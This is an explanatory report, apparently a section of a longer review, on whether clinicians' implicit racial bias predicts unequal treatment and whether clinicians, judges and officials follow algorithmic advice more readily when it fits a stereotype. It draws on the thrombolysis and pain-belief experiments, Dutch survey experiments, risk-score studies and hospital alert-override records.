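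This research addresses three easily confused questions: whether clinicians have implicit associations, whether they treat otherwise identical patients differently, and whether those with stronger associations treat patients more unequally. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. If every doctor in a hospital treated 80% of the patients in group A and 70% of equally ill patients in group B, the gap would be serious, but scores on the Implicit Association Test couldn't predict which doctors produced it, because all the doctors would behave alike. If half the doctors favoured A by ten percentage points and the other half favoured B by ten, the scores might separate the two kinds of doctor perfectly, even though the hospital treated both groups at the same rate.

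### How the test works

In the race version, faces and words appear on a screen, and the person sorts each one by pressing one of two keys. In one part, White faces share a key with pleasant words such as "joy", and Black faces share the other key with unpleasant words such as "evil". In another part, the pairings are swapped. Someone who associates good things more strongly with White people than with Black people will usually sort faster when White faces and pleasant words share a key. Researchers vary the order of the two parts between participants so that practice doesn't distort the average. One version for doctors instead uses terms such as "adherent" and "resistant" to test whether they associate Black patients with ignoring medical advice.

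The result is a D-score. The standard calculation, which *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* summarises, is:

D = (mean time with Black and pleasant paired − mean time with White and pleasant paired) ÷ standard deviation of all the person's response times

A doctor might take 900 milliseconds on average when Black faces share a key with pleasant words and 740 when White faces do, a difference of 160. If the standard deviation of all the doctor's times is 400, the score is 160 ÷ 400, or 0.40. A second doctor with the same difference but a standard deviation of 640 would score 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow or erratic people from getting extreme scores just because all their time differences are large.

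A positive score indicates a pro-White association. *Pilot investigation into the influence of racial implicit bias* (Gonzalez, Deno and colleagues, 2026) uses the common labels, which call a score neutral between −0.15 and 0.15, slight up to 0.35, moderate up to 0.65, and strong above that. The first doctor would have a moderate preference and the second a slight one. In John Tierney's *In Bias Test, Shades of Gray* (*New York Times*, 2008), the psychologist Hart Blanton objected to such labels, saying that a small group of researchers had looked at the distribution of scores and decided what terms seemed about right. The labels describe where a score falls on the scale and don't measure how unequally the person treats others.

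Scoring the Implicit Association Test involves choices about how to treat errors, very slow or fast responses, and practice trials. Richetin, Costantini and colleagues (2015) compared 420 combinations of these choices in *Should We Stop Looking for a Better Scoring Algorithm*.

### What one person's score means

People often score differently when they take the test a second time. A meta-analysis cited in *Effects of Cyberball on cognitive vulnerability for suicide in youth* found an average correlation of about 0.50 between the two scores. Agreement between different parts of a single sitting is higher, at 0.80, so some of what the test measures probably varies from day to day. Blanton pointed out that seeing pictures of African Americans enjoying a picnic is enough to lower people's scores.

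The White physicians tested by Gonzalez and colleagues had an average score of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Suppose one of them scores 0.70, a "strong" preference. With a correlation of 0.50 between tests, the best prediction for a second score is halfway back to the average, or about 0.52. The 95% range for that score runs from about −0.25 to 1.28, and the chance of another "strong" result is a little over one in three. A hospital that used a single test to identify biased doctors would get a substantially different list if it retested them the following month.

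Group averages are much more dependable. With the same spread of scores, the average for 220 doctors has a standard error of about 0.03, so researchers can establish that doctors as a group tend to be biased in one direction while knowing little about any one of them.

Unreliable scores also make real relationships look weaker. If doctors' underlying associations correlated at 0.30 with a perfectly measured tendency to treat patients unequally, their IAT scores would correlate with it at only about 0.21, which is 0.30 multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability (0.50). One decision about an invented patient is a poor measure of that tendency and would lower the correlation further. Researchers would need roughly 175 doctors for an 80% chance of detecting even a correlation of 0.21.

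### Clinicians' associations and their treatment of matched patients

Clinicians score much like everyone else on tests of implicit bias. *Implicit Racial/Ethnic Bias Among Health Care Professionals* (Hall and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 15 studies and found low to moderate bias against people of colour in all but one. *A decade of studying implicit racial/ethnic bias in healthcare providers* (Maina and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 37 studies, of which 31 found bias in favour of White or lighter-skinned people. However, Asian physicians in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues averaged −0.02, which is neutral.

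Researchers can test whether clinicians treat matched patients differently without using an IAT. They usually write a case description, called a vignette, and randomly change one fact about the patient, such as race or sex. *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* (FitzGerald and Hurst, 2017) includes 25 articles that used only this method. In one experiment, 256 primary care doctors in Britain and the United States asked midlife women with symptoms of heart disease the fewest questions and prescribed them the least of the appropriate medication. In another, with 544 American physicians, the patient's race and sex made no significant difference to treatment preferences, but social circumstances did. In a third, American clinicians recommended intrauterine contraception more often to poor Black and Latina women than to poor White women, while race had no effect among better-off women.

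Clinicians sometimes treat matched patients differently, but which group gets more treatment depends on the treatment and the setting. A difference may also be justified. French cancer specialists chose different treatments for older and younger patients, and age can be a good clinical reason to do so. Even an unjustified difference may not come from implicit bias, because clinicians may act on a belief they would openly state.

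### The thrombolysis experiment

Green, Carney and colleagues ran the first experiment to compare doctors' IAT scores with their treatment decisions, published in 2007 as *Implicit Bias Among Physicians and Its Prediction of Thrombolysis Decisions*. In 2005 they emailed all 776 internal and emergency medicine residents at four academic medical centres in Boston and Atlanta. Each participant read about a 50-year-old man with chest pain and an electrocardiogram suggesting a heart attack. A randomly chosen photograph showed him as either Black or White. The researchers made the photographs by morphing several faces together and matched them for apparent age and attractiveness. Angioplasty, a procedure to open the blocked artery, was not available, so participants had to decide whether to attempt thrombolysis, a drug treatment to dissolve the clot. They then answered direct questions about their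 racial attitudes and took three IATs.

The main analysis excluded 67 of the 287 clinicians who finished the study because they had heard from colleagues what it was about. The remaining 220 reported no racial preference, but their average score on the standard race IAT was clearly pro-White. They recommended thrombolysis for 52% of Black patients and 48% of White patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, clinicians with higher pro-White scores were less likely to recommend it for Black patients and more likely to recommend it for White patients (P = 0.009). An IAT about cooperation with medical procedures showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant (P = 0.21).

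Green and colleagues argue that there was a disparity even though the treatment rates were nearly equal. Participants rated heart disease as a more likely cause of the pain in the Black patient (4.08 on a five-point scale) than in the White patient (3.71), so in their view participants should have treated the Black patient more often. When the researchers compared treatment with diagnosis directly, the racial difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06).

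According to Tierney, Neal Dawson and Hal Arkes found in the data that doctors with low scores strongly favoured the Black patient, while doctors with high scores only slightly favoured the White one. Suppose low scorers treat 65% of Black patients and 45% of White patients, and high scorers treat 45% and 50%. The scores then predict a 25-point shift towards White patients, but the high scorers, who are supposedly biased, come closer to treating the two groups equally.

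Green, Carney and Banaji (2009) reply in *Response to Dawson and Arkes* that their statistical test concerns only how the racial difference changes with the score, that it is a mistake to use it to judge doctors at particular points on the scale, and that they had made no causal claim. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but it means the test cannot support the conclusion a hospital would most like to draw, that doctors with high scores are the ones who treat Black patients unfairly.

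Among the 67 participants who knew about the study, the relationship was reversed, and those with higher pro-White scores were more likely to treat the Black patient. The researchers saw this as a sign that doctors can recognise a bias and correct for it. That may be right, but these doctors were not a random subset and may have differed from the others in other ways. The reversal also means that a vignette study can produce misleading results if participants guess its purpose.

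### False beliefs about pain

In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) studied beliefs that people were willing to state. They collected responses from 418 medical students and residents and analysed the 222 who were White, American-born native English speakers. Each participant read two cases, an ankle fracture and a kidney stone, one with a Black patient and the other with a White patient. The researchers varied which patient had which condition. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and suggested a medication. The researchers counted a narcotic as the accurate choice because at least eight of ten experienced physicians had recommended one for each case.

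Participants then judged 15 statements about biological differences, 11 of which measured false beliefs. One of these was that Black people's skin is thicker than White people's. About 40% of first-year students and 25% of residents called it at least possibly true. Half of all participants accepted at least one of the false statements, but most accepted very few, and on average they accepted about 12%.

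Across all participants, neither pain ratings nor treatment accuracy differed significantly by the patient's race, and differences appeared only when the researchers took beliefs into account. Participants whose endorsement of false beliefs was one standard deviation above average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the White patient's, and their treatment accuracy was 15 percentage points lower for the Black patient. Those one standard deviation below average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, with no significant difference in accuracy. The treatment result is somewhat fragile because it was significant in the main analysis (P = 0.018) but fell just short of significance in two models designed for yes-or-no outcomes (P = 0.061 and 0.054).

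The review *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* (2022) presents this experiment as evidence of implicit bias and reports that the students were more likely to believe Black patients had smaller brains. Both descriptions are inaccurate, because the participants did not take an IAT and no more than 2% of any year group accepted the statement about brain size. Hoffman and colleagues note that, except for the thrombolysis study, earlier research had not found that explicit or implicit racial attitudes predicted bias in judging or treating pain. They attribute the bias to misinformation, which a medical school can correct by teaching the facts.

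### Simulated patients under pressure

Experiments with written vignettes could miss a real effect because they give doctors time to think, while doctors in a busy clinic may rely more on mental shortcuts. To try to address this, Gonzalez and colleagues had 75 early-career physicians in New York see actors (standardised patients) over video. Time pressure, interruptions and ambiguous symptoms made the encounters harder. Neither the physicians nor the actors knew that the study concerned race, and the physicians took the IATs only at the end.

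Actors played two patients. One was a man whose nausea and upper abdominal pain came from a heart condition, acute coronary syndrome, and who mentioned the revealing details only if the physician asked. The other was a woman whose rib fracture still hurt after ordinary painkillers. In each case, some physicians saw a Black actor and others a White one. Two researchers graded the physicians' notes from 1, for the most accurate reasoning, to 4. The heart case was difficult. Twenty percent of physicians sent the man straight to an emergency department, and 28% diagnosed a digestive problem.

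Gonzalez and colleagues calculated 12 correlations between IAT scores and clinical performance, and none was statistically significant. The largest, 0.36, linked stereotypes about medical cooperation with worse reasoning about the Black heart patient (P = 0.075), while the corresponding correlation for the White patient was negligible. These results offer little support for their suggestion that stereotypes may matter more than general dislike. Even if no real correlations existed, about one of 12 tests should produce a P value of 0.075 or lower, and the difference between the Black and White correlations isn't significant either.

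The experiment also does not rule out an effect of implicit bias. The largest correlation was based on only 25 physicians, and in a sample of that size a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the largest correlation runs from −0.04 to 0.66, which includes both no relationship and a strong one.

### Why the reviews disagree

Dehon, Weiss and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Implicit Racial Bias*, considered only studies that compared physicians' IAT scores with their clinical decisions. Chacon-Acevedo, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in their review *Implicit Bias in Health Professionals*, catalogued the instruments researchers have used to measure implicit bias.

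| Review | Studies | What it included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | 15 | Implicit racial bias in clinicians and trainees | Bias in all but one; links with communication and health outcomes more often than with treatment |
| FitzGerald and Hurst | 42 | Many kinds of bias in physicians and nurses; 17 articles used implicit measures and 25 used vignettes alone | 35 found bias |
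| Dehon and colleagues | 9 | Physicians' IAT scores and clinical decisions | Two found a link, both with low-quality evidence |
| Maina and colleagues | 37 | Racial IATs in all types of health care provider | Of 14 studies of care using vignettes or simulated patients, six found a link and eight did not |
| Chacon-Acevedo and colleagues | 93 | Any instrument used to assess implicit bias | 42 instruments; fewer than half of the studies reported data on reliability or validity |

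The most striking count, 35 of 42, measures something different from the others. FitzGerald and Hurst included experiments without any implicit measure because they assumed that most clinicians consciously try to ignore facts such as race, so unequal responses probably come from implicit processes. Their total therefore includes both studies showing that clinicians have implicit associations and studies showing that they respond differently to different patients. It is not a count of studies in which the associations predicted the responses.

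They also report that every study testing for a correlation found more bias alongside worse care, which seems to contradict Dehon's result. The search dates may explain much of the difference. Their search ended in March 2013, while Dehon and colleagues searched up to 2016. Gonzalez and colleagues cite five studies, all published between 2014 and 2016, that found no association between implicit bias and disparities in clinical reasoning.

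The reviews also define care differently. Dehon's review covers physicians' clinical decisions, while some of the six positive studies in the review by Maina and colleagues concerned empathy or the expected bond with a patient. In the same review, all seven studies of real conversations between clinicians and patients found that clinicians with stronger bias communicated less well. Only two studies examined clinical results in real patients, and their findings conflicted.

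These reviews count significant results, which is a crude way to combine small studies. If the true correlation were 0.15, a study of 100 doctors would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting it, so most studies of that size would miss it. If there were no relationship and each study ran one test, we would expect fewer than one of Maina's 14 studies to be positive by chance, but six were. Many studies run several tests, however, and journals may be more willing to publish positive findings, so that count could be inflated. A weak and inconsistent relationship fits these counts better than a strong one or none.

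According to Chacon-Acevedo and colleagues, 40 of their 93 studies used some form of IAT. Many of the other instruments were questionnaires that ask for opinions directly, such as scales of attitudes toward obese people. Most psychologists would say that these measure explicit rather than implicit attitudes. The review also gives the number of studies in *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* (Meidert, Dönnges and colleagues, 2023) as 38, but that paper included 87 articles from 81 studies.

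Newer studies haven't settled whether implicit bias predicts clinicians' decisions. Kalbaugh, Beidelman and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Racial Bias and Unintentional Harm in Vascular Care*, surveyed 218 specialists who treat claudication, a condition in which narrowed arteries limit walking. Of these, 72% had pro-White scores, and pro-White bias was associated with low-value care for Black patients. In earlier work, they had found that Black patients were more likely to undergo early procedures on arteries below the knee, which guidelines do not support. Bias can therefore mean too much treatment as well as too little, and a hospital that looked only for undertreatment would miss the excess.

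The evidence on communication has also become more mixed. *Clinician Bias and Patient Experience in Cancer Genetic Counseling* (2026) found almost no correlation between counsellors' implicit scores and how Black patients rated their working relationship. The stereotypes that counsellors reported about patients in medical settings did predict worse ratings, with correlations of −0.32 to −0.39.

### The dispute over prediction

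Psychologists have argued about the same question outside medicine. In a 2009 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, Anthony Greenwald, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues put the average correlation between race IAT scores and behaviour toward other races at about 0.24. They concluded that the test predicted such behaviour better than people's descriptions of their own attitudes. In a 2013 meta-analysis, critics led by Frederick Oswald put the correlation at about 0.15 and found that the IAT did no better than simple questionnaires. At that correlation, scores account for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Arif and Schlotfeldt (2021), in *Gaps in Measuring and Mitigating Implicit Bias in Healthcare*, side with the critics on prediction but think the test can be useful in teaching.

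Greenwald, Banaji and Brian Nosek replied in 2015 that small effects can have large consequences when they affect many people, or the same person many times. The arithmetic is sound. Suppose a patient needs ten successive decisions to go well, from the first referral to the last follow-up, and each does so for 95% of patients in group A and 93% in group B. About 60% of group A will get through all ten, compared with 48% of group B. A two-point difference at each step, too small for any study of ordinary size to detect, produces a 12-point gap over all ten.

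But effects accumulate like this only if they consistently favour the same group. The thrombolysis experiment is a poor example, because doctors at opposite ends of the scale favoured different patients and the overall rates were almost equal. Even a strong correlation between scores and decisions does not show that decisions favour one group on average. The argument also assumes that the associations cause the behaviour, which correlations alone can't establish. And it doesn't support judging individual doctors by their scores, since an effect can matter across a health system and still be far too weak to identify which doctors are responsible.

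Although the IAT is a weak predictor, as its critics point out, clinicians could still treat patients very unequally for reasons it doesn't measure, including the false beliefs that Hoffman's participants openly endorsed. A hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians respond unequally will learn more from their decisions than from their IAT scores.

### Decisions made without an algorithm

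None of this work by itself shows that clinicians use algorithms in a biased way. The doctors and students in these three experiments had no risk score or recommendation, and adding one could make their decisions more or less biased. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that implicit bias has less influence when objective guidelines direct the decision than when the situation is ambiguous. A clear and accurate alert might therefore reduce the influence of stereotypes. But a clinician who believes that Black patients feel less pain might dismiss an alert about a Black patient's pain and accept the same alert about a White patient. This would be selective adherence, or following advice more often when it agrees with a stereotype. To find out which happens, researchers have to show clinicians identical advice about different patients and compare their decisions with those of clinicians who received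 no advice.

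## Following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype

Selective adherence can turn equally good advice into unequal treatment. Researchers have studied it mostly outside medicine, in decisions about teachers and criminal defendants.

### How a prior belief changes the response to a score

A clinician usually has some expectation about a patient before reading the software's output. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine that expectation with new evidence. It uses odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

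Odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the alert appears for patients who have the condition than for patients who don't. Suppose it is 4 in two patient groups, A and B, and treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 50%. A clinician believes that 30% of group A patients with these symptoms have the condition, but only 15% of group B patients do. After the same alert, the clinician's estimate rises to 63% for a patient in A and 41% for a patient in B, so the clinician treats only the patient in A. If the true figure is 25% in both groups, the risk after the alert is 57% for both patients, and both should be treated.

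This clinician's mistake is in the earlier belief, since they gave the alert the same weight for both patients and combined it with that belief correctly. With a more informative alert, one with a likelihood ratio of 16, the estimates would be 87% and 74%, and the clinician would treat both patients. Unequal priors therefore do the most harm when the evidence is moderately strong.

A prior can be unjustified because it is false, like the belief that Black people have thicker skin. It can also come from records of unequal care, since doctors who have rarely tested a group for a disease will rarely have found it there. Or it may be true of the population but not of the patients in the clinic, who are there because they have symptoms.

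Even an accurate belief about a group can lead a clinician astray if the score already accounts for it. When a probability is well calibrated in both groups, a clinician who adjusts it for group membership counts the same information twice.

Expectations can also affect how closely a clinician checks the advice. Suppose a clinician opens the chart for 30% of the alerts that seem plausible and 90% of those that seem surprising, and finds a reason to dismiss the alert in 40% of the charts opened. The clinician will override 12% of the plausible alerts and 36% of the surprising ones. Each override may have a sound reason, so an auditor who read only the overrides would miss the unequal checking. The clinician accepted 70% of the plausible alerts without opening the chart, but only 10% of the surprising ones.

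### The Dutch experiments

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice*, describe the concern that officials will adopt an algorithm's advice when it matches their stereotypes, and so discriminate against disadvantaged groups. They had already tested this idea in three survey experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

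The experiment with 605 people tested for automation bias. Participants received a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and they did not follow it more often when it came from an algorithm.

The experiment with 904 people also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the human expert, so the experiment gives no sign that software caused it. But it was a weak test of that difference. If participants were spread evenly over the four combinations of adviser and ethnicity, and about half followed the advice, the difference between the effect of ethnicity with the algorithm and its effect with the expert would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

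The result could also reflect ordinary discrimination, with the advice influencing decisions about both teachers equally. Suppose that without advice, 40% of people would decide against the minority teacher and 30% against the majority teacher, and that an unfavorable prediction adds 20 percentage points in each case. People would then appear to follow the advice 60% of the time for the minority teacher and 50% for the majority teacher. Comparing an algorithm with a human expert can't show which explanation is right, because participants in both conditions received advice.

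The experiment with 1,345 civil servants repeated the design, and participants did not show selective adherence. As in the other two experiments, they did not defer to the algorithm more than to the human expert.

### Awareness or a failed replication

The researchers suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination because of the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. It used a risk model, among other tools, that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the experiment took place shortly after the scandal.

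This explanation is reasonable, and officials who had just watched colleagues disgraced over a biased algorithm may well have been more careful. But the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in other ways. They may have had more training in equal treatment, more practice in judging people on paper, or a stronger wish to look fair in a survey. The thrombolysis experiment suggests that a wish to look fair could matter a lot, since the relationship between bias scores and treatment reversed among doctors who knew what the study was about.

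The original effect may also have been smaller than it first seemed, or due to chance. The sample of civil servants was the larger of the two, so the null result is hard to attribute to a lack of participants. But a significant result and a non-significant one don't necessarily conflict. In a hypothetical case, the gap in adherence is 8 points among the 904 original participants and 3 points among the 1,345 civil servants. With each sample split in half, the margins of error would be about 6.5 and 5.3 points, so only the first gap would be significant. Yet the 5-point difference between the gaps would have a margin of error of more than 8 points, so the results would be compatible with the same modest effect in both experiments.

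Further experiments could separate these explanations. If awareness suppresses the bias, reminding a random half of ordinary participants about the scandal should shrink the bias, and civil servants in a country without such a scandal should still show it. If the original finding was a fluke, neither should happen. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a follow-up that repeats the experiment and makes a random subset of participants accountable before they decide, but their conference abstract gives no results. No independent replication appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. One experiment supports selective adherence to this kind of advice and a larger one does not, and the scandal is a plausible but untested reason for the difference.

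The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is weaker evidence of selective adherence than it looks. Officials acted on flags that fell heavily on minorities, but the model counted nationality as a risk, so its output was already biased. Evidence of selective adherence would have to show that officials were more sceptical of the same flag when it concerned a Dutch family.

### Risk scores for criminal defendants

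Unlike the Dutch experiments, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) included a group that received no advice. The researchers recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, how likely each one was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. A randomly selected group also saw a risk score. All the defendants had in fact been released, so the researchers knew the outcomes and could pay participants more for accurate estimates.

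The score came from a model trained on American court records. The model used age, type of offence, and previous arrests, convictions and failures to appear, but not race or gender. It was well calibrated and about as accurate as tools used in courts. Participants could see each defendant's race and gender as well as the facts the model used.

Because both groups of participants judged the same 500 defendants, the researchers could measure how far the score moved the average estimate for each one:

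Influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

If people estimate a defendant's risk at 30% without the score and 42% after seeing a score of 50%, the score moved their estimate 12 of the 20 points between 30% and 50%. Its influence is therefore 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. An influence of 0 means participants ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

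When the score was lower than participants' unaided estimate, its influence was almost identical for Black and White defendants, at about 0.6. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants (P = 0.02). Selective adherence predicts this stronger influence of higher scores for Black defendants, but it also predicts that participants would resist lower scores more when the defendant was Black, and they did not.

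Higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, a difference that is small in practical terms and not quite statistically significant (P = 0.076). A separate analysis of each individual prediction found a significant difference (P = 0.003), but it treats many judgments of the same defendant as independent and so probably overstates the certainty. Lower scores changed estimates much more, reducing them by an average of 14 points for both races.

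The researchers also counted how often participants who saw the score departed from it:

| Participant's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Same as the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Race did not significantly predict the departures from the score once the researchers accounted for the defendants' other characteristics. Participants tended to go above the score for people who were younger, were accused of violence, or had more arrests, convictions or missed court dates. The Black defendants had longer records on average. The model had already used those characteristics, so Green and Chen conclude that participants were counting them twice. In the analysis of influence, however, race did matter for upward adjustments even after they accounted for criminal history. The evidence that participants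 responded to race itself therefore comes only from the influence measure.

Double-counting can disadvantage a group even when the doctor holds no belief about it. Suppose a model estimates a 40% risk that a patient will stop taking a drug, and the estimate already accounts for the patient's missed appointments. A doctor who notices the missed appointments and doubles the odds arrives at 57%, and may decide not to prescribe. If patients in group B miss more appointments because they have less reliable transport, the doctor will withhold the drug from them more often. Unlike warranted discounting, double-counting makes the judgment worse.

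In the experiment too, participants were generally less accurate when they departed from the score. Those who saw it made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but less accurate ones than the model alone. Their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. It is therefore unlikely that they were overriding the score selectively because they had spotted its mistakes.

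The score nevertheless made participants' predictions more accurate for both groups. Seeing it closed about 59% of the accuracy gap between unaided participants and the model, and this share was nearly the same for Black and White defendants. Someone could accurately cite the experiment against risk scores, because people used them unequally, or in favour of them, because they reduced errors for both groups.

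Participants made predictions but did not decide whom to release. Green and Chen (2020) later pointed out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* that such decisions balance risk against other goals, so better predictions don't guarantee better decisions. A score could lead people to give risk more weight than they otherwise would, which would change their decisions even if their predictions stayed the same.

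### How judges depart from recommendations

Judges in Kentucky have used a risk tool since 1976. In the version introduced in March 2011, court staff added up points for 12 questions about matters such as pending charges and missed court dates (McKay, 2025, *Who decides*). Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. Judges learned the category but not the score, and decided on bail within a few minutes over the phone. In June 2011, a new law recommended releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. About 90% of defendants qualified, but in the preceding months judges had released only 32% of defendants in these categories without money bail. A judge could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words.

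*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) estimated the effect of recommending leniency by comparing changes in decisions for defendants covered by the recommendation with changes for high-risk defendants, who were not covered. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50%, but Black defendants benefited less than White defendants with identical scores. This closely resembles case one, in which identical outputs lead to unequal decisions.

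Most of the difference, however, came from differences between judges. Those whose courts handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for defendants of any race. An earlier analysis by the same economist had suggested something closer to stereotyping. According to The Intercept (2020), it found that judges treated "moderate risk" as low for White defendants and as high for Black ones. The later result points to a different problem, similar to the example of the two even-handed doctors who acted on alerts at very different rates.

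Albright thinks that judges follow recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can share the blame with the legislature, but judges in more racially mixed places may feel that the recommendation protects them less. If so, a judge could follow the same recommendation more often for some defendants than for others, even while believing that they pose the same risk.

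The racial result should be treated with some caution. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a revised version of the paper, reduced the main estimate to between 30% and 40% for defendants near the high-risk threshold. The law had also required judges to consider the risk category, which they had previously done in only about 80% of cases, so part of the original effect came from the prediction. The revised abstract and outline no longer mention the analysis by race. Green and Chen summarise Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the reform as finding no effect on racial disparities, while Albright cites it as evidence that uneven responses across the state can widen them.

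Virginia gave judges risk scores for use in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, although judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. A 2019 version of the abstract reports racial disparities both in the scores and in how judges used them. Judges were more likely to follow a recommendation of leniency when the defendant was White.

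That finding does not mean the tool made sentencing more unequal. *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, a Bacon's Rebellion blog post about the study, says the researchers found no statewide increase in racial disparities, though the pattern differed among the judges most likely to use the scores. Judges may have been more lenient toward White defendants before they had the scores, and continued to be afterward.

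Judges also departed from the scores for young defendants, tending to be lenient even though the tool treated youth as a strong sign of future offending. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) interprets such systematic departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to offend again and still think that prison would be unjust. Calling this leniency a bias in the judges' response would require an argument that age should not count. Nobody has offered a comparable justification for giving White defendants more benefit from the same score.

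### What applies to medicine

Evidence from courts and experiments confirms that people can respond unequally to an output that treats groups alike, but the size of the effect will not transfer to a hospital. The Mechanical Turk workers had no professional training and spent a median of 12 minutes on the task. Clinicians know more about the condition, can examine the patient, and often see how the case turns out. They may be better at recognising a poor prediction, or more confident in overriding a good one.

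Medical alerts also differ in their consequences, because they usually recommend care, whereas a prediction of poor performance or future crime can harm the person it describes. A negative stereotype may therefore make clinicians follow some alerts more and others less. A clinician who thinks that patients in group B exaggerate pain might act on 60% of alerts recommending stronger pain relief for them and 75% for group A. The same clinician might act on 75% of warnings about opioid misuse in group B and 60% in group A. If each group receives equal numbers of the two alerts, the overall rate will be 67.5% for both groups. A study that pooled all alerts would find no bias, although the clinician's responses to both types of alert would reduce pain relief for group B. To test for selective adherence, researchers need to specify the stereotype in advance and look separately at advice that agrees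 with it and advice that conflicts with it.

Judges and clinicians also risk blame for different mistakes. McKay notes that a judge's mistakes become visible only after a lenient decision, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done. In a hospital, the visible mistake is often failing to act on an alert about a patient who then deteriorates. This gives clinicians a reason to follow such alerts for everyone, which could reduce any effect of stereotypes. But it would protect patients unevenly if clinicians expected some patients' families to complain less.

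*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts*, published in February 2026, reports a field experiment with 19,545 university applications, using a design that hospitals could adapt. The experiment tested only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person, which avoids having to establish whether the algorithm or the expert is right. Two equally accurate models often disagree about individual patients, so a hospital could randomly choose which model's score the clinician sees and then measure how much a higher score increases treatment in each patient group. If a ten-point increase raised treatment by eight percentage points in group A and three in group B, the clinicians would be responding unequally to the advice itself, whatever they would have done without it.

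## How clinicians respond to alerts for different patients in hospital records

Hospitals have records of how clinicians responded to millions of real alerts. In the two largest studies of these records, clinicians acted on alerts at nearly the same rate for Black and White patients. Researchers have found larger differences in which alerts patients receive and in how clinicians treat patients when no alert appears.

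Almost all of this evidence concerns rule-based alerts, which appear when a patient meets conditions written into the software, such as an overdue vaccination or a dose above a set limit. Researchers know much less about how clinicians respond to machine-learning scores.

### Override rates for Black and White patients

James Cimino analysed 5,120,114 alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital for *Racial Disparity in Clinical Alert Overrides* (*American Medical Informatics Association Annual Symposium* proceedings, 2021). Clinicians overrode 82.27% of alerts for Black patients and 81.30% for White patients. They therefore accepted 17.73% and 18.70%, a difference of about ten fewer acceptances per 1,000 alerts for Black patients, or about 5% fewer in relative terms.

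A one-point gap among millions of alerts is probably not due to chance, although the same clinicians and patients appear in the data many times. It could arise because the groups had different mixes of alerts. If clinicians override one type of alert 90% of the time and the rest 70% of the time, a group whose share of the first type is five percentage points higher will have an override rate one point higher. When Cimino compared the groups alert by alert, some differences were statistically significant but generally small. Clinicians' reasons for overriding were also broadly similar across groups, and he concluded that any racist behaviour was not widely systemic.

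Individual clinicians varied a great deal, and Cimino recommended studying them more closely. Some of this variation is bound to be chance. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each have an 18% chance of accepting any alert, regardless of the patient's race, and each receives 100 alerts for Black patients and 100 for White patients. About 50 of them will still show a gap of at least 11 percentage points in either direction. Before calling any clinician biased, an investigator would need to show that the gaps vary more than this. Real biases in opposite directions could also cancel out in the average.

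*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from New York University, examined 2,849,606 primary care alerts involving 512 clinicians and 258,254 patients. The alerts came from two years, one before the COVID-19 pandemic and one after its acute phase. The researchers excluded practices that tied responses to financial incentives. They counted an alert as acted on if the clinician used it to take a clinically meaningful action, such as placing an order or recording a diagnosis. Acknowledging, postponing or dismissing the alert did not count. By this standard, clinicians acted on 14.65% of alerts.

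When the researchers compared responses to the same alert, they found no significant difference between White patients and any other racial or ethnic group. A simpler analysis that did not control for the specific alert found that clinicians acted on alerts for Black patients about 1.8% less often, in relative terms, than on alerts for White patients, and more often on alerts for Asian and Hispanic patients. Clinicians took a little under one action per visit in response to alerts, so the difference for Black patients is about one fewer action in every 60 visits.

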